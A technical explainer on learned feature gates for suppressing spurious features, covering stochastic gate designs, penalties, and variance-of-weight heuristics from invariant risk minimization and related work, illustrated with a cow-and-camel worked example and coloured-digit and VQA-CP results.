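# Learned input masks that suppress spurious features, and how far weight variance can guide them

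## What does a learned input mask do, and which features should it remove?

A learned input mask is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each input of a predictive model, trained together with the model. Each number, called a gate, multiplies its input, so a gate at 1 leaves the input unchanged and a gate at 0 removes it. Researchers often use such masks to pick a few informative measurements out of thousands, such as genes in a small medical data set. A harder use is to remove inputs that help during training but whose relationship to the outcome will not last. One family of methods uses the model's coefficients to find these inputs, and closes a gate when its input's coefficient keeps changing across data sources or over time.

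The usual example is a classifier that sorts photographs into cows and camels. Most cows stand on green pasture and most camels on sand, so the colour of the ground predicts the animal fairly well, but it fails for a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows in different places. It labelled a cow in an Alpine meadow "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

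Suppose the classifier works on a few quantities that an earlier stage has extracted from the photograph. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses body shape, background colour, and the temperature or time when the photograph was taken. Each is a *feature*, meaning an input coordinate or network activation that a predictor can use. The animal is the *target*, written Y. A *weight* is the coefficient that a linear predictor, or the last layer of a network, gives to a feature. An *environment* is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as all the photographs from one country.

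Background colour is then a *spurious feature*, because it helps prediction in training but its link to the target changes in other environments. Body shape has an *invariant relationship* with the target, meaning that the link is the same in every environment of interest, including those not yet photographed. Temperature doesn't help predict the target, and keeping it adds a little noise to the estimates but no systematic error.

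### Why pooled training uses the background

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine two countries where 80% and 90% of cow pictures, respectively, show green pasture. Pooled training (empirical risk minimization) merges the two sets of pictures and minimizes the average error across them.

This report's own calculation illustrates the effect on the weights, and every figure in it except the 80% and 90% is an assumption. Half the photographs show cows and half show camels, each country supplies half the photographs, and camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. A shape detector is right 75% of the time in both countries, and its mistakes are unrelated to the background. Each cue, shape or background, equals +1 if it points to a cow and −1 if it points to a camel. The best predictor adds the two cues, each multiplied by the weight ln(p/(1−p)),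 where p is the share of photographs in which that cue is right.

| | Shape: right, weight | Background: right, weight |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 75%, 1.10 | 80%, 1.39 |
| Country 2 | 75%, 1.10 | 90%, 2.20 |
| Pooled | 75%, 1.10 | 85%, 1.73 |

The pooled predictor gives the background a weight of 1.73 and shape a weight of 1.10, so it follows the background whenever the two disagree. It calls everything on grass a cow, and is right 85% of the time. In a third country, where only 10% of cows stand on grass and only 10% of camels on sand, it is right 10% of the time, while shape alone would still be right 75% of the time. The problem is visible only in the two rows above the pooled one, where the background's weight changes from 1.39 to 2.20 while the shape's weight stays the same. Pooling the data averages this difference away. Arjovsky and colleagues object to shuffling training data for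 the same reason.

These percentages match a benchmark of coloured handwritten digits that Arjovsky and colleagues designed, in which digit shape corresponds to the animal and ink colour to the ground. Javed, White and Bengio (2020), in *Learning Causal Models Online*, tested a plain linear learner on a version of this benchmark. The learner scored 85.03% when the link between colour and label resembled the one in training, and 10.01% when that link was reversed.

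A more accurate shape detector helps only partly. At 95% accuracy its weight would be 2.94, which exceeds the background's 1.73. But the background would keep its weight, and two independent background cues of that strength, such as grass and a fence, would together exceed the shape's weight with 3.47. The scale of the features also matters. In the cow-and-camel model of *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), the animal's features are a hundred times smaller than the background's, so a predictor that relies on the animal alone needs very large weights. If training favours small weights, the predictor will rely on the background even if the animal would suffice.

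The evidence on whether today's image models still rely on the background depends partly on how that reliance is measured. Beery and colleagues found that a classifier's error rose from 19.06% at familiar camera sites to 41.04% at new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered both figures, but the error still more than doubled (8.14% to 19.56%), so the background cannot have been the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues more generally that accuracy can drop on unusual backgrounds because a model confuses similar classes, so a drop doesn't necessarily show that the model relies on the background.

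Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, have better evidence, though it concerns neighbouring objects more than scenery. Recent models scored 5.4 to 11.0 points lower on objects with unusual neighbours than on objects with their usual ones. More data did not close the gap, which was 9.5 points for CLIP, trained on 400 million image–caption pairs, and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, trained on about two billion. They also showed people and models synthetic scenes in which an object appeared either alone or beside things it never accompanies in the training set. People's recall of the object fell by one point, and a conventionally fine-tuned model's fell by 31. The objects were plainly visible, so poor visibility probably doesn't explain the model's drop.

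### One gate per feature

Write the features of one example as a vector x and the gates as a vector m of the same length. The masked predictor is

f(m ⊙ x),

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and f is any predictor, linear or not. With m = (1, 0) in the cow example, only the shape term 1.10 · s survives, and no change in the background can reach the output. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) uses this form with gates that are exactly 0 or 1, and keeps the rejected part, (1 − m) ⊙ x, for a separate purpose: finding environments in unlabelled data.

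A linear predictor can undo the effect of a half-closed gate by increasing the feature's weight. If the background's gate is 0.5, the predictor can double the weight from 1.73 to 3.47 and make the same predictions as before. Arjovsky and colleagues found that when they gradually shrank a spurious feature towards zero, the refitted weight grew without limit to compensate, until the feature vanished. So either the gate has to close completely, or something else in the training has to limit the weights.

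The mask also needs features that mean the same thing across examples. A pixel in the lower left corner can show grass in one photograph and a hoof in another, so a fixed gate on that pixel can't remove the background. For images, the gates usually belong deeper in the network, on activations that respond to ground colour or body shape anywhere in the frame.

The masks discussed here are the same for every input and stay fixed after training. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) attaches one gate, with one trainable parameter, to each input feature. *GRAFT* (2026), a model that predicts the time until an event such as death or relapse, applies the same gates to all subjects in a training batch, so that the gates reflect a feature's importance in the population rather than in one patient. Attention instead computes new weights for each input. A saliency map also changes with each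 input, but it ranks features by their influence on a prediction the model has already made, without removing any.

Some designs combine shared and per-sample selection. *ProtoGate* (2023) applies a selection shared by all samples and then refines it for each sample, and *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (2023) lets the gates depend on context variables. But a mask that depends on the input can leak the spurious feature it is meant to remove. For example, if a gate on body shape opens on grass and closes on sand, the predictor can still distinguish the two backgrounds by whether it receives any shape signal, even when the background's own gate is closed.

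Ordinary feature selection and the removal of spurious features also have conflicting aims. A penalty on the number of open gates closes those that contribute little, so it removes temperature and keeps background. A mask against spurious features has to remove what may be the strongest predictor in the training data, and so lose accuracy wherever the spurious correlation still holds. Training error cannot justify that choice, so the literature took its justification from the study of causality.

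### Causes and effects of the target

Take three variables in a chain:

X₁ → Y → X₂

X₁ might be rainfall upstream, Y the level of a river and X₂ the number of sandbags in the street. Rainfall and sandbags both predict the river's level, but only rainfall causes it. The number of sandbags is an *effect of the target*. In Arjovsky and colleagues' numerical version of such a chain, X₁ is random with variance σ², Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. Their two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20.

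A regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both environments. A regression on X₂ alone gives σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. These two weights differ only slightly, but the environments of interest also include ones in which someone has interfered with X₂. If the council delivers a million sandbags in a dry month, the rule based on X₂ predicts a river level of more than 950,000, while the rule based on X₁ is unaffected.

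In this literature, an *intervention* replaces one of the equations and leaves the others as they were. Y still equals X₁ plus noise after an intervention on X₁ or X₂, although intervening on X₁ changes the values Y takes. Only an intervention on Y itself can break the link from causes to target. Predicting Y from its effect X₂ is less stable because it means running the equation for X₂ backwards, and the result depends on how widely Y varied and how noisy X₂ was, both of which interventions can change. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) shows that prediction from causes remains stable when the predictor includes all the direct causes of Y, but may not if it leaves one out.

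The cow photographs do not fit the chain neatly, because the cow does not cause the green background. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of spurious links: the label generating the feature, a hidden common cause, and selection, where the way of collecting data favours certain combinations. Pasture behind cows looks like selection, perhaps with some common cause as well.

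Even whether body shape causes the label is open to argument. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an invented dialogue between two students. One holds that pixels are effects of the thing depicted, and the other that they cause the label, since a human annotator looks at the picture and then writes "cow". The second view fails for an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy. Keeping causes and dropping effects is therefore a poor rule for image data, and it may be stricter than necessary. In one of the tasks Grunenwald and colleagues used, a film's genre shapes the words of its plot summary, so all the useful features are effects of the target. Training for invariance still beat pooled training on this task when they reversed the spurious link, provided the proportions of the genres stayed the same across environments.

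### From invariance to the variance of a weight

Causal relationships should still hold when an intervention changes other parts of a system. Peters and colleagues trace this idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who wrote about the "autonomy" of equations in 1944, and they use it to look for causes. Given data from several environments, they test sets of features and keep the sets whose relationship to the target does not differ between environments. The set of direct causes is likely to be one of them. Arjovsky and colleagues extended the idea to inputs such as pixels, where nobody can list the causal variables in advance. They look for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment, and enforce this with a penalty on gradients.

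Later methods, including masks, adopt the premise that a relationship that has held across differing environments is more likely to last than one known only from pooled data. It may still not last, and Peters and colleagues point out that invariance rules out almost nothing if the environments are identical.

Javed and colleagues proposed the variance heuristic for a predictor that never stops learning. Under this heuristic, a feature whose weight keeps changing is probably spurious, so its gate should close. The heuristic relies on whether a weight has been *steady*, meaning that it has hardly moved in the data so far. Being steady is different from being *invariant*, which covers environments nobody has seen, and from being *causal*, which concerns what produces the target.

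Javed and colleagues declined to call their steady features causal, and one of their checks shows why they were right to be cautious. They held the link between colour and label at 85% throughout training, so there was no change for a weight to track. Their feature search kept colour, and accuracy fell from 84.01% to 13.99% when the link was reversed. According to Gu and colleagues, invariant and causal features do coincide when there are enough interventions and they act only on the features, not on the target.

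A cause's weight can also vary between environments. In the three-variable chain, a joint regression on X₁ and X₂ gives the cause a weight of 0.091 in the first environment and 0.048 in the second, while the effect's weight rises by exactly the same amount, from 0.909 to 0.952.

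## How can a keep-or-drop choice be trained by gradient descent?

Gradient descent improves a model by making many small changes to its parameters, each in the direction that lowers the training loss. A gate that can only be 0 or 1 can't be changed by small amounts. Trying every mask is practical only for a handful of features, because d features allow 2^d masks, which is over a billion for thirty features.

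The cow example has only two features, so all four masks fit in a table. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the correct animal, averaged here over the pooled photographs, so lower is better. Calculations in this section without a cited source are this report's own.

| Shape gate | Background gate | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.354 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.423 |
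| 1 | 0 | 0.562 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

One way to get a gradient is to make the choice random. Each gate opens with some probability π, and training adjusts π instead of the gate. The expected loss changes smoothly with π. The gradient with respect to one gate's π is the average loss with that gate open minus the average loss with it closed. If the shape gate opens half the time, the gradient for the background gate is (0.354 + 0.423)/2 − (0.562 + 0.693)/2 = −0.239, so gradient descent makes the background gate more likely to open.

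These averages run over every setting of the other gates, so computing them exactly is still infeasible for large d. Sampling a few masks takes little compute, but *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* points out that with few samples even the sign of the estimated gradient is unreliable. Most methods therefore replace the binary gate with a continuous one during training.

### Gates that can move gradually

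The simplest continuous gate is a sigmoid, m = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is a trainable number. The gate is 0.95 at g = 3 and 0.05 at g = −3, and ordinary gradient descent can move it anywhere in between, but it never reaches exactly 0. *Gated Information Bottleneck for Generalization in Sequential Environments* (Alesiani, Yu and Yu, 2021) multiplies the sigmoid by a second, hard mask that is 0 wherever the sigmoid is below 0.5, so g = −3 removes the feature completely.

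Two papers independently proposed a random version of the sigmoid gate: Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and *The Concrete Distribution* (2016). Their method covers choices among any number of options. For a choice between keeping and dropping it reduces to

s = sigmoid( [ln(π/(1−π)) + ln(u/(1−u))] / τ ),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a setting called the temperature. As τ approaches 0, s approaches a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability π. All the randomness is in u, which doesn't depend on π, so for each draw of u the training procedure can calculate how s responds to a small change in π.

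A low temperature makes the gate nearly binary but its gradient noisy. For example, when π = 0.5 and τ = 1, the derivative of s with respect to the log-odds ln(π/(1−π)) is 0.16 for u = 0.8 and 0.25 for u = 0.5. At τ = 0.1, the same draws give 0.00001 and 2.5, so most draws produce almost no gradient and a few produce a large one. Jang and colleagues usually start at a high temperature and lower it during training, but *The Concrete Distribution* found no important benefit from doing so.

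This gate never reaches 0 either. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, solved this by stretching s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and clipping the result to between 0 and 1, so that values of s below 0.083 become exactly 0 and values above 0.917 become exactly 1. They named the result the *hard concrete* gate and used it to shrink neural networks. In their image networks, one gate controls a whole feature map, which is the output of one pattern detector applied at every position in the picture.

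*Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* replaces the stretched sigmoid with a clipped Gaussian:

m = max(0, min(1, μ + ε)),

where μ is trainable and ε is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and a fixed standard deviation σ. The gate is open, at least partly, whenever μ + ε is above 0. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, the chance of that is

P(m > 0) = P(ε > −μ) = 1 − Φ(−μ/σ) = Φ(μ/σ).

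The paper starts every gate at μ = 0.5 with σ = 0.5, so each gate has a Φ(1) = 0.84 chance of being open. A hard concrete gate with log-odds of zero and the settings of Louizos and colleagues has almost the same chance, 0.83. The table shows how a clipped Gaussian gate changes as μ falls. Its last column gives the share of draws strictly between 0 and 1, the only draws in which a small change in μ affects the prediction.

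| μ (σ = 0.5) | Chance that the gate is open | Share of draws with a gradient from the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.977 | 0.477 |
| 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.683 |
| 0.0 | 0.500 | 0.477 |
| −0.5 | 0.159 | 0.157 |
| −1.0 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

Without noise, a gate with negative μ would be 0 in every draw, and the prediction error could never reopen it. With noise, it still opens occasionally. In the paper's example, an informative feature's gate closed early in training and reopened after about 4,000 passes through the data, while the gate in a noise-free version stayed shut.

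### Why a penalty on open gates keeps the background

Nothing so far pushes the gates to close. The usual remedy is to add a penalty λ · Σ Φ(μⱼ/σ) to the loss, where the sum over all features j is the expected number of open gates. For 500 features at the starting values, that number is about 421. The penalty depends smoothly on each μ, so gradient descent can reduce it along with the prediction error. Its initial gradient with respect to μ is largest at σ = 0.5, which is why *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* chose that value. Recent work uses the same gate and penalty. *GRAFT* sets λ to 0.01, and *Unsupervised Feature Selection Through Group Discovery* (2025) applies the gates to unlabeled data while sorting the features into groups.

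Suppose each open gate in the cow example adds λ to the loss. Of the four possible masks, the one with the lowest total loss keeps both features when λ is below 0.068, only the background when λ is between 0.068 and 0.270, and neither feature when λ is above 0.270. No value of λ selects shape alone, because the total loss for that mask is always 0.140 higher than for the background alone.

The theory behind the method leads to the same choice. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* justifies its gates as a search for the set of features with the highest mutual information with the target, meaning the set that most reduces uncertainty about it. In the pooled photographs, the background removes 0.270 units of uncertainty and shape removes 0.131. The calculation ignores how the relationship varies between countries. The figures would be the same if 70% of cows in one country and 100% in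 the other stood on grass, because the pooled share would still be 85%.

A mask against spurious features therefore needs a second signal that measures instability. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* uses the clipped Gaussian gates to select informative features and a separate penalty on differences between the environments' gradients to favour invariant ones. Variance-guided masks measure instability by changes in the feature's weight.

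### A half-closed gate may suppress nothing

Even with a good signal, a half-closed gate may have no effect, because a linear predictor can enlarge the weight to compensate. Penalizing the gate's value doesn't prevent this. With a gate of 0.01 and a weight of 173, the background can keep its effective weight of 1.73 at one hundredth of the penalty for a fully open gate.

The expected-count penalty is harder to evade because it depends on the probability that the gate is open, not on how far it opens. The noise also makes evasion harder, because a larger weight magnifies the random swings of a half-open gate, and these swings usually raise the prediction error.

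Without a penalty, the gate's final value may reflect little more than where training started. For gates with no upper limit, Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025) prove in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* that the squared weight minus the squared gate stays constant if training takes very small steps and nothing penalizes the gate or the weight. Suppose the best fit requires the gate times the weight to equal 1. A run that starts with a gate of 0.5 and a weight of 0 ends with a gate of 1.06 and a weight of 0.94. If the weight starts at 3 instead, the gate ends at 0.34 and the weight at 2.98. Both runs produce the same predictor, so the gate of 0.34 doesn't mean the feature matters less.

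Weight decay, the standard way to limit weights, penalizes their squares. *spred* (Ziyin and Wang, 2022) analyzes this penalty when it applies to both factors, the gate and the weight. For a given product v, the sum of their squares has a minimum of 2|v|, reached when the factors are equal in size. A gate of 0.5 with a weight of 2 has a penalty of 4.25, while a gate of 1 with a weight of 1 makes the same predictions with a penalty of 2, so compensating for the smaller gate with a larger weight now increases the penalty. Training with this penalty is equivalent to penalizing |v| directly, as in the lasso, a regression method that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero.

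But the lasso, like the count of open gates, removes weak features rather than unstable ones. If the gate cannot exceed 1, weight decay on both factors even favours a fully open gate for any feature with an effective weight above 1, including the background at 1.73. Weight decay is still useful alongside a signal of instability, because when that signal lowers the background's gate, the decay term penalises any growth in the weight that would compensate.

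Louizos and colleagues offer a weight penalty that doesn't shrink the gates. They multiply each squared weight by the probability that its gate is open, however far it is open, so doubling the weight behind a half-open gate quadruples the penalty on that weight. Weight decay restrains the predictor less in deep networks. *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) shows that a network can shrink the weights in one layer and enlarge those in another without changing its output, which weakens the penalty on large weights in any one layer.

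Freezing the weights while the gates train prevents any weight from growing to offset a closing gate. Alesiani and colleagues train the whole network on the first environment and then adjust only the gates on later ones. The drawback is that the remaining features keep the weights they learned while the dropped ones were present.

### Soft and hard masks

A mask can also be hard throughout training. The *straight-through* method makes predictions with gates of exactly 0 or 1, but calculates the gradient as if the gates were soft. The predictor therefore never adapts to gate values between 0 and 1. However, the gradient is biased because it is calculated for a slightly different function from the one that produced the prediction.

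Jang and colleagues compared the options on networks with 200 on/off units. One network predicted the lower half of a handwritten digit from its upper half. Its error was 58.5 with soft units, 59.3 with a straight-through version of the same method, and 72.0 with REINFORCE, an older estimator that is unbiased but noisy. For a second network, which learned to generate digits, the errors were 105.0, 111.5 and 112.2, respectively. Neither task involved selecting features, but the gradient problem is the same. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* defines its mask as binary but trains soft gates, stating that optimizing the binary mask has high variance.

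The choice of soft gate also matters. Louizos and colleagues preferred the hard concrete gate because a distribution with a single peak, like the Gaussian, imitates a coin toss poorly. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* argues that the hard concrete gate's noise produces extreme values more often, which makes the selection erratic. In 20 runs that each kept about six pixels to tell a handwritten 3 from an 8, the number of selected pixels had a variance of 3.8 with hard concrete gates and 1 with Gaussian ones. The selected pixels were also more consistent with Gaussian gates, and accuracy was similar (91.7% and 92.4%). This consistency clearly matters when deciding which features to trust, though it hardly matters which units survive when compressing a network. The comparison comes from the Gaussian gate's inventors, and it varied only the random starting point on one data set. Consistency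 also doesn't show that the selected features are the right ones, since a method that chose the background every time would be perfectly consistent.

Whether a closed gate should be able to reopen depends on how reliable the instability signal is. One version of Alesiani and colleagues' hard mask never readmits a dropped feature. This stops a spurious feature from returning while its link to the target happens to be stable. But if a few unusual batches closed the gate on body shape, the predictor would lose shape permanently. Gaussian noise allows a closed gate to reopen, although at μ = −1 only about one draw in forty-four opens it.

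After training, the noise is removed and each gate is fixed at max(0, min(1, μ)). On synthetic data, *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* found that these values settled at 0 or 1. When the signal was weak, training until they settled could overfit, so the paper suggests stopping early and keeping the features whose gates exceed a cutoff such as 0.5. Applying the cutoff rounds each gate to 0 or 1, which changes the predictor. If the background has a gate of 0.6 and a weight of 2.89, its effective weight is 1.73. Rounding the gate up to 1 raises the effective weight to 2.89, so the weights need refitting once the mask is final.

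Leaving the gates soft avoids the refit but lets some of the spurious feature through. With a gate of 0.05 and a weight of 10, a shift of 4 units in the feature moves the output by 2. A gate of exactly zero blocks any shift and removes the need to measure the feature. In a breast cancer data set with 221 variables, the Gaussian gates kept only two, and the resulting model ranked patients' survival times slightly better than a network that used all 221 (a concordance index of 0.633 against 0.612).

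## How does the variance of a weight become a decision to mask a feature?

Javed and colleagues designed their mask for a learner that trains continuously, one example at a time. This learner can't compare data from two countries directly, because months may pass between the last photograph from one and the first from the other, and no label marks the change. But if the learner always fits the most recent data, the weight on a green background in the cow example moves towards 1.39 during a run of photographs from the first country and towards 2.20 during a run from the second, while the weight on body shape stays at 1.10. The method measures how much each weight moves and closes the gates of the features whose weights move most.

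The features in this method are either present (1) or absent (0). Javed and colleagues define a feature f as spurious if E[y | f = 1], the average target among examples in which the feature is present, slowly changes over time. This is close to Arjovsky and colleagues' definition, but it uses distant stretches of time instead of named environments, so it can be applied without knowing when or why conditions changed.

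None of the worked examples below comes from the papers, though several use the papers' settings.

### A running variance for each weight

The predictor is linear and takes one gradient step on each new example. Next to each weight w, the method stores a running mean u and a running variance v. Whenever the feature is present, it updates both:

u_new = α · u_old + (1 − α) · w

v_new = β · v_old + (1 − β) · (w − u_new)(w − u_old)

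The constants α and β lie between 0 and 1 and determine how slowly old values lose influence. When the feature is absent, u and v keep their values. The product in the second line comes from Welford's 1962 method, which computes a variance in a single pass without storing past values.

Suppose the weight on green background has long been steady at 1.39, then jumps to 2.20 and stays there. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.8, the two statistics change as follows.

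| Green backgrounds seen since the jump | Weight w | Running mean u | Running variance v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 1.47 | 0.118 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 1.72 | 0.248 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 1.92 | 0.168 |
| 30 | 2.20 | 2.17 | 0.007 |

The variance v rises while the mean lags behind the weight, then returns to nearly zero, so it measures the weight's recent movement. If a feature's link to the target changes only once, v is high for a limited time, and the mask has to act within that time.

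The experiments used much longer memories. With α = 0.999, the mean covers roughly the last 1,000 examples in which the feature was present, and with β = 0.9999, the variance covers roughly the last 10,000. The paper states that β should be smaller than α, but in these settings it is larger.

### From the variance to the gate

Each feature's gate is σ(g), where σ is the sigmoid function and g starts at 0, so every gate starts half open. The learner first trains for 500,000 steps with the gates fixed. After that, the method changes each g once every 50,000 steps:

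gᵢ ← gᵢ − (vᵢ − v̄) / ‖v‖²

Here v̄ is the average of v over all features and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared values. The formula lowers the gates of features with above-average variance and raises the gates of features with below-average variance.

The paper's test uses twelve features, ten for the identity of a digit and two for its ink colour. Suppose v is 0.01 for each digit feature and 0.10 for each colour feature, so v̄ is 0.025 and ‖v‖² is 0.021. The first update moves g to −3.57 for the colour features and +0.71 for the digit features, which gives gates of 0.03 and 0.67. If v stays the same, a second update moves the gates to 0.0008 and 0.81. Training lasts a million steps, enough for about ten updates.

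This rule moves the gate using only v, not the prediction loss, so the mask can remove a feature that is useful but unstable. In the cow example, closing the background's gate raises the log loss from 0.354 to 0.562, so gradient descent on the loss would open it again. Under this rule, the loss can't reopen the gate, and the predictor has to use the features that remain.

With a gate of 0.03, the background would need a weight of about 60 to keep its effective weight of 1.73. The method discourages such a large weight with an L1 penalty, which penalizes each weight in proportion to its absolute value, as the lasso does.

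The paper's appendix gives a different rule. After a warm-up of three million of the five million steps, it subtracts p · v from the vector of g values at every step, where p is a small constant. Because this rule doesn't subtract the average and v is never negative in principle, every gate falls, and stable features differ from unstable ones only in how fast this happens. With the values of v from the example and p = 0.0001, two million steps would lower g by 20 for colour and by 2 for the digits. The colour gates would then be practically zero and the digit gates 0.12, which the digit weights could offset by growing. With p = 0.000001, the colour gates would only fall to 0.45.

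Javed and colleagues tried values of p from 0.001 down to 0.000001. The main text and the appendix give different rules and numbers of steps for the same experiment, so it's unclear which version produced the published accuracies. Both rules also work poorly when all features are about equally stable or equally noisy.

### The coloured-digit test

The test is an online version of the coloured digits task of Arjovsky and colleagues. The target is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. Javed and colleagues flipped 25% of the targets at random, so a predictor that identifies every digit correctly and ignores colour is right 75% of the time. In this first test, the learner receives twelve on/off features instead of the image, ten for the digit and two for the colour.

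During training, the colour green indicates target 1 with a probability of either 0.8 or 0.9. At each step, this probability has a 0.01% chance of switching to the other value, so it switches about a hundred times in a million steps. The learner never observes the probability. The digit weights stay stable throughout, because in this test the colour depends only on the target. After training, Javed and colleagues froze the learner and tested it on 100,000 steps under the training conditions and on 100,000 steps in which green indicated target 1 with a probability of 0.1.

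| Method | Accuracy, training conditions | Accuracy, colour reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain online learning | 85.03% | 10.01% |
| Invariant risk minimization on the latest example only | 85.01% | 9.99% |
| Invariant risk minimization given the hidden environment | 75.01% | 75.00% |
| Variance mask | 75.00% | 75.01% |

The mask reached the ceiling for a predictor that ignores colour. It gave up ten points under the training conditions to do so.

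In this comparison, invariant risk minimization, the gradient-penalty method of Arjovsky and colleagues, also trained gates, with the weights fixed at 1. It succeeded only when the experimenters sorted the examples into batches by the hidden probability, while the mask matched that result from an unsorted stream. Giving it a memory of 100,000 or 500,000 past examples instead didn't help, and its accuracy with reversed colours stayed at about 10%.

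The mask needs the data in their original order. When Javed and colleagues stored the examples in a buffer of 500,000 and drew from it at random, v no longer singled out the colour features. A buffer of that size spans about fifty switches, so green indicates target 1 about 85% of the time in any stretch of the shuffled data. Because this correlation no longer changes, the colour weight settles near 1.73. Shuffling is routine in machine learning because it usually makes training more stable, so using this method means changing a standard step of training.

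The mask failed with four of 36 combinations of learning rate, weight penalty and p, so the result didn't depend on a lucky choice of settings. Invariant risk minimization with the hidden environment failed with eight of 36. But the conditions favoured the mask, because the experimenters supplied colour as separate features and colour's link to the target changed often enough to keep v high.

### Searching for features in raw images

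A second experiment removed the first of these advantages. The learner received 14-by-14-pixel images, which a small network had to turn into 100 on/off features before the linear predictor could use them. Javed and colleagues also widened the gap between the two training conditions, so that green indicated target 1 with probability 0.76 in one and 0.99 in the other.

They trained this network with a random search, which they call perturbations with backtracking. Gradient descent was impractical because an accurate estimate of v can take thousands to millions of steps, and the gradients would have to be followed back through all of them. Each round of the search randomly changes between 0.001% and 0.3% of the network's parameters, then refits the linear predictor. Half of the rounds keep the change if it lowers the sum of v over all features, and the other half keep it if it lowers the prediction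 loss. Without the rounds for the loss, the search could drive v to zero by making every feature useless. The two kinds of round change different layers, which limits the conflict between them.

Refitting the predictor online after every change would have been slow, so Javed and colleagues took a shortcut that they describe as cheating. They sampled one large batch with the hidden probability at 0.76 and another at 0.99, fitted a linear predictor to each, and used the sum of squared differences between the two sets of weights in place of v. Over 100 random changes, this offline sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the online sum of v.

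The search reached 68.83% accuracy under the training conditions and 68.73% with the colours reversed, averaged over ten runs. The small gap shows that the final features carried hardly any information about colour. Both are about six points below the ceiling of 75%, so the features probably captured digit shape imperfectly. The better of two versions of invariant risk minimization scored 63.87% with the colours reversed, though Javed and colleagues suspected that careful tuning could raise it to the same level.

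In the check with the link fixed at 85%, the same search with the same settings kept colour. This is good evidence that the search had removed colour because its weight varied, not because the network or the random changes happened to favour shape. But the shortcut used the hidden environment, so the image results directly test a comparison of weights between two known environments, and they support the online method only indirectly, through the correlation of 0.91.

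### One classifier per environment

With environments known in advance, there is no need to wait for a weight to move. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization*, fitted a separate classifier in each environment and penalized the differences between them. Their task was visual question answering, in which a model answers written questions about pictures. One network with parameters θ extracts features from every picture and question, and each environment e has its own matrix of weights W_e on those features. Training minimizes

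Σ_e loss_e(W_e, θ) + λ · Var(W_e),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the model uses the average of the matrices, W̄.

Teney and colleagues define the variance in two ways, where E is the number of environments:

absolute variance = (1/E) Σ_e ‖W_e − W̄‖₂²

relative variance = (1/E) Σ_e ( ‖W_e − W̄‖₂ / ‖W_e‖₁ )²

The norm ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the entries' absolute values. With two environments, the absolute variance is a quarter of the squared difference that Javed and colleagues used in their offline search, so the two methods penalize the same quantity up to a constant factor.

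In the cow example, the weights on shape and background are (1.10, 1.39) in the first country and (1.10, 2.20) in the second, so the absolute variance is 0.164 and the relative variance is 0.021. Making both features ten times larger would shrink the weights to a tenth and the absolute variance to 0.0016, but the predictions and the relative variance would stay the same. Teney and colleagues introduced the relative version because the size of the weights varies widely early in training, which made it hard to find one good value of λ. The relative version also prevents the network from lowering the penalty just by enlarging its features. However, it divides by the size of the whole matrix, so it doesn't put individual features on a common scale.

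Teney and colleagues ran their main test on VQA-CP, a data set in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. When a question opens with "What sport", the usual answer is tennis in training but skiing in the test. A model that guesses from the first words of the question therefore does well in training and badly in the test. Each question has one of 65 type labels. They assigned these types at random to up to 18 environments and got the best results with 15. The table gives accuracy on questions whose answers are not yes, no or a number.

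| Training | Held-out training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled training | 54.74% | 43.33% |
| Random environments | 53.34% | 43.51% |
| Environments from automatic clusters of questions | 54.10% | 46.35% |
| Environments from question types | 53.87% | 47.60% |
| Absolute instead of relative variance | 51.44% | 46.17% |
| No variance penalty | 40.76% | 39.14% |

When the data was split into environments at random, the same penalty gained only 0.18 points over pooled training. A random split gives each environment the same mix of questions, so the classifiers differ only by chance. This matches the shuffling result of Javed and colleagues. In the cow example, two random halves of the pooled photographs would both give the background a weight of about 1.73, so no measure of variance would distinguish the background from shape.

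Comparing against the row without a penalty exaggerates the penalty's contribution. Accuracy on held-out training questions also fell by 14 points in that row, which suggests that classifiers trained separately on small parts of the data don't average well. Pooled training and random environments are fairer baselines, and the gain over them is about four points.

Part of that gain depends on knowing where the problem is. The makers of VQA-CP deliberately changed the link between question type and answer, and Teney and colleagues admit that using the type labels somewhat defeats the purpose of the data set. The automatic clusters, which don't need these labels, still gained three points. On VQA v2, the data set from which VQA-CP was made, the method barely lowered overall accuracy, from 61.09% for the baseline to 61.08%.

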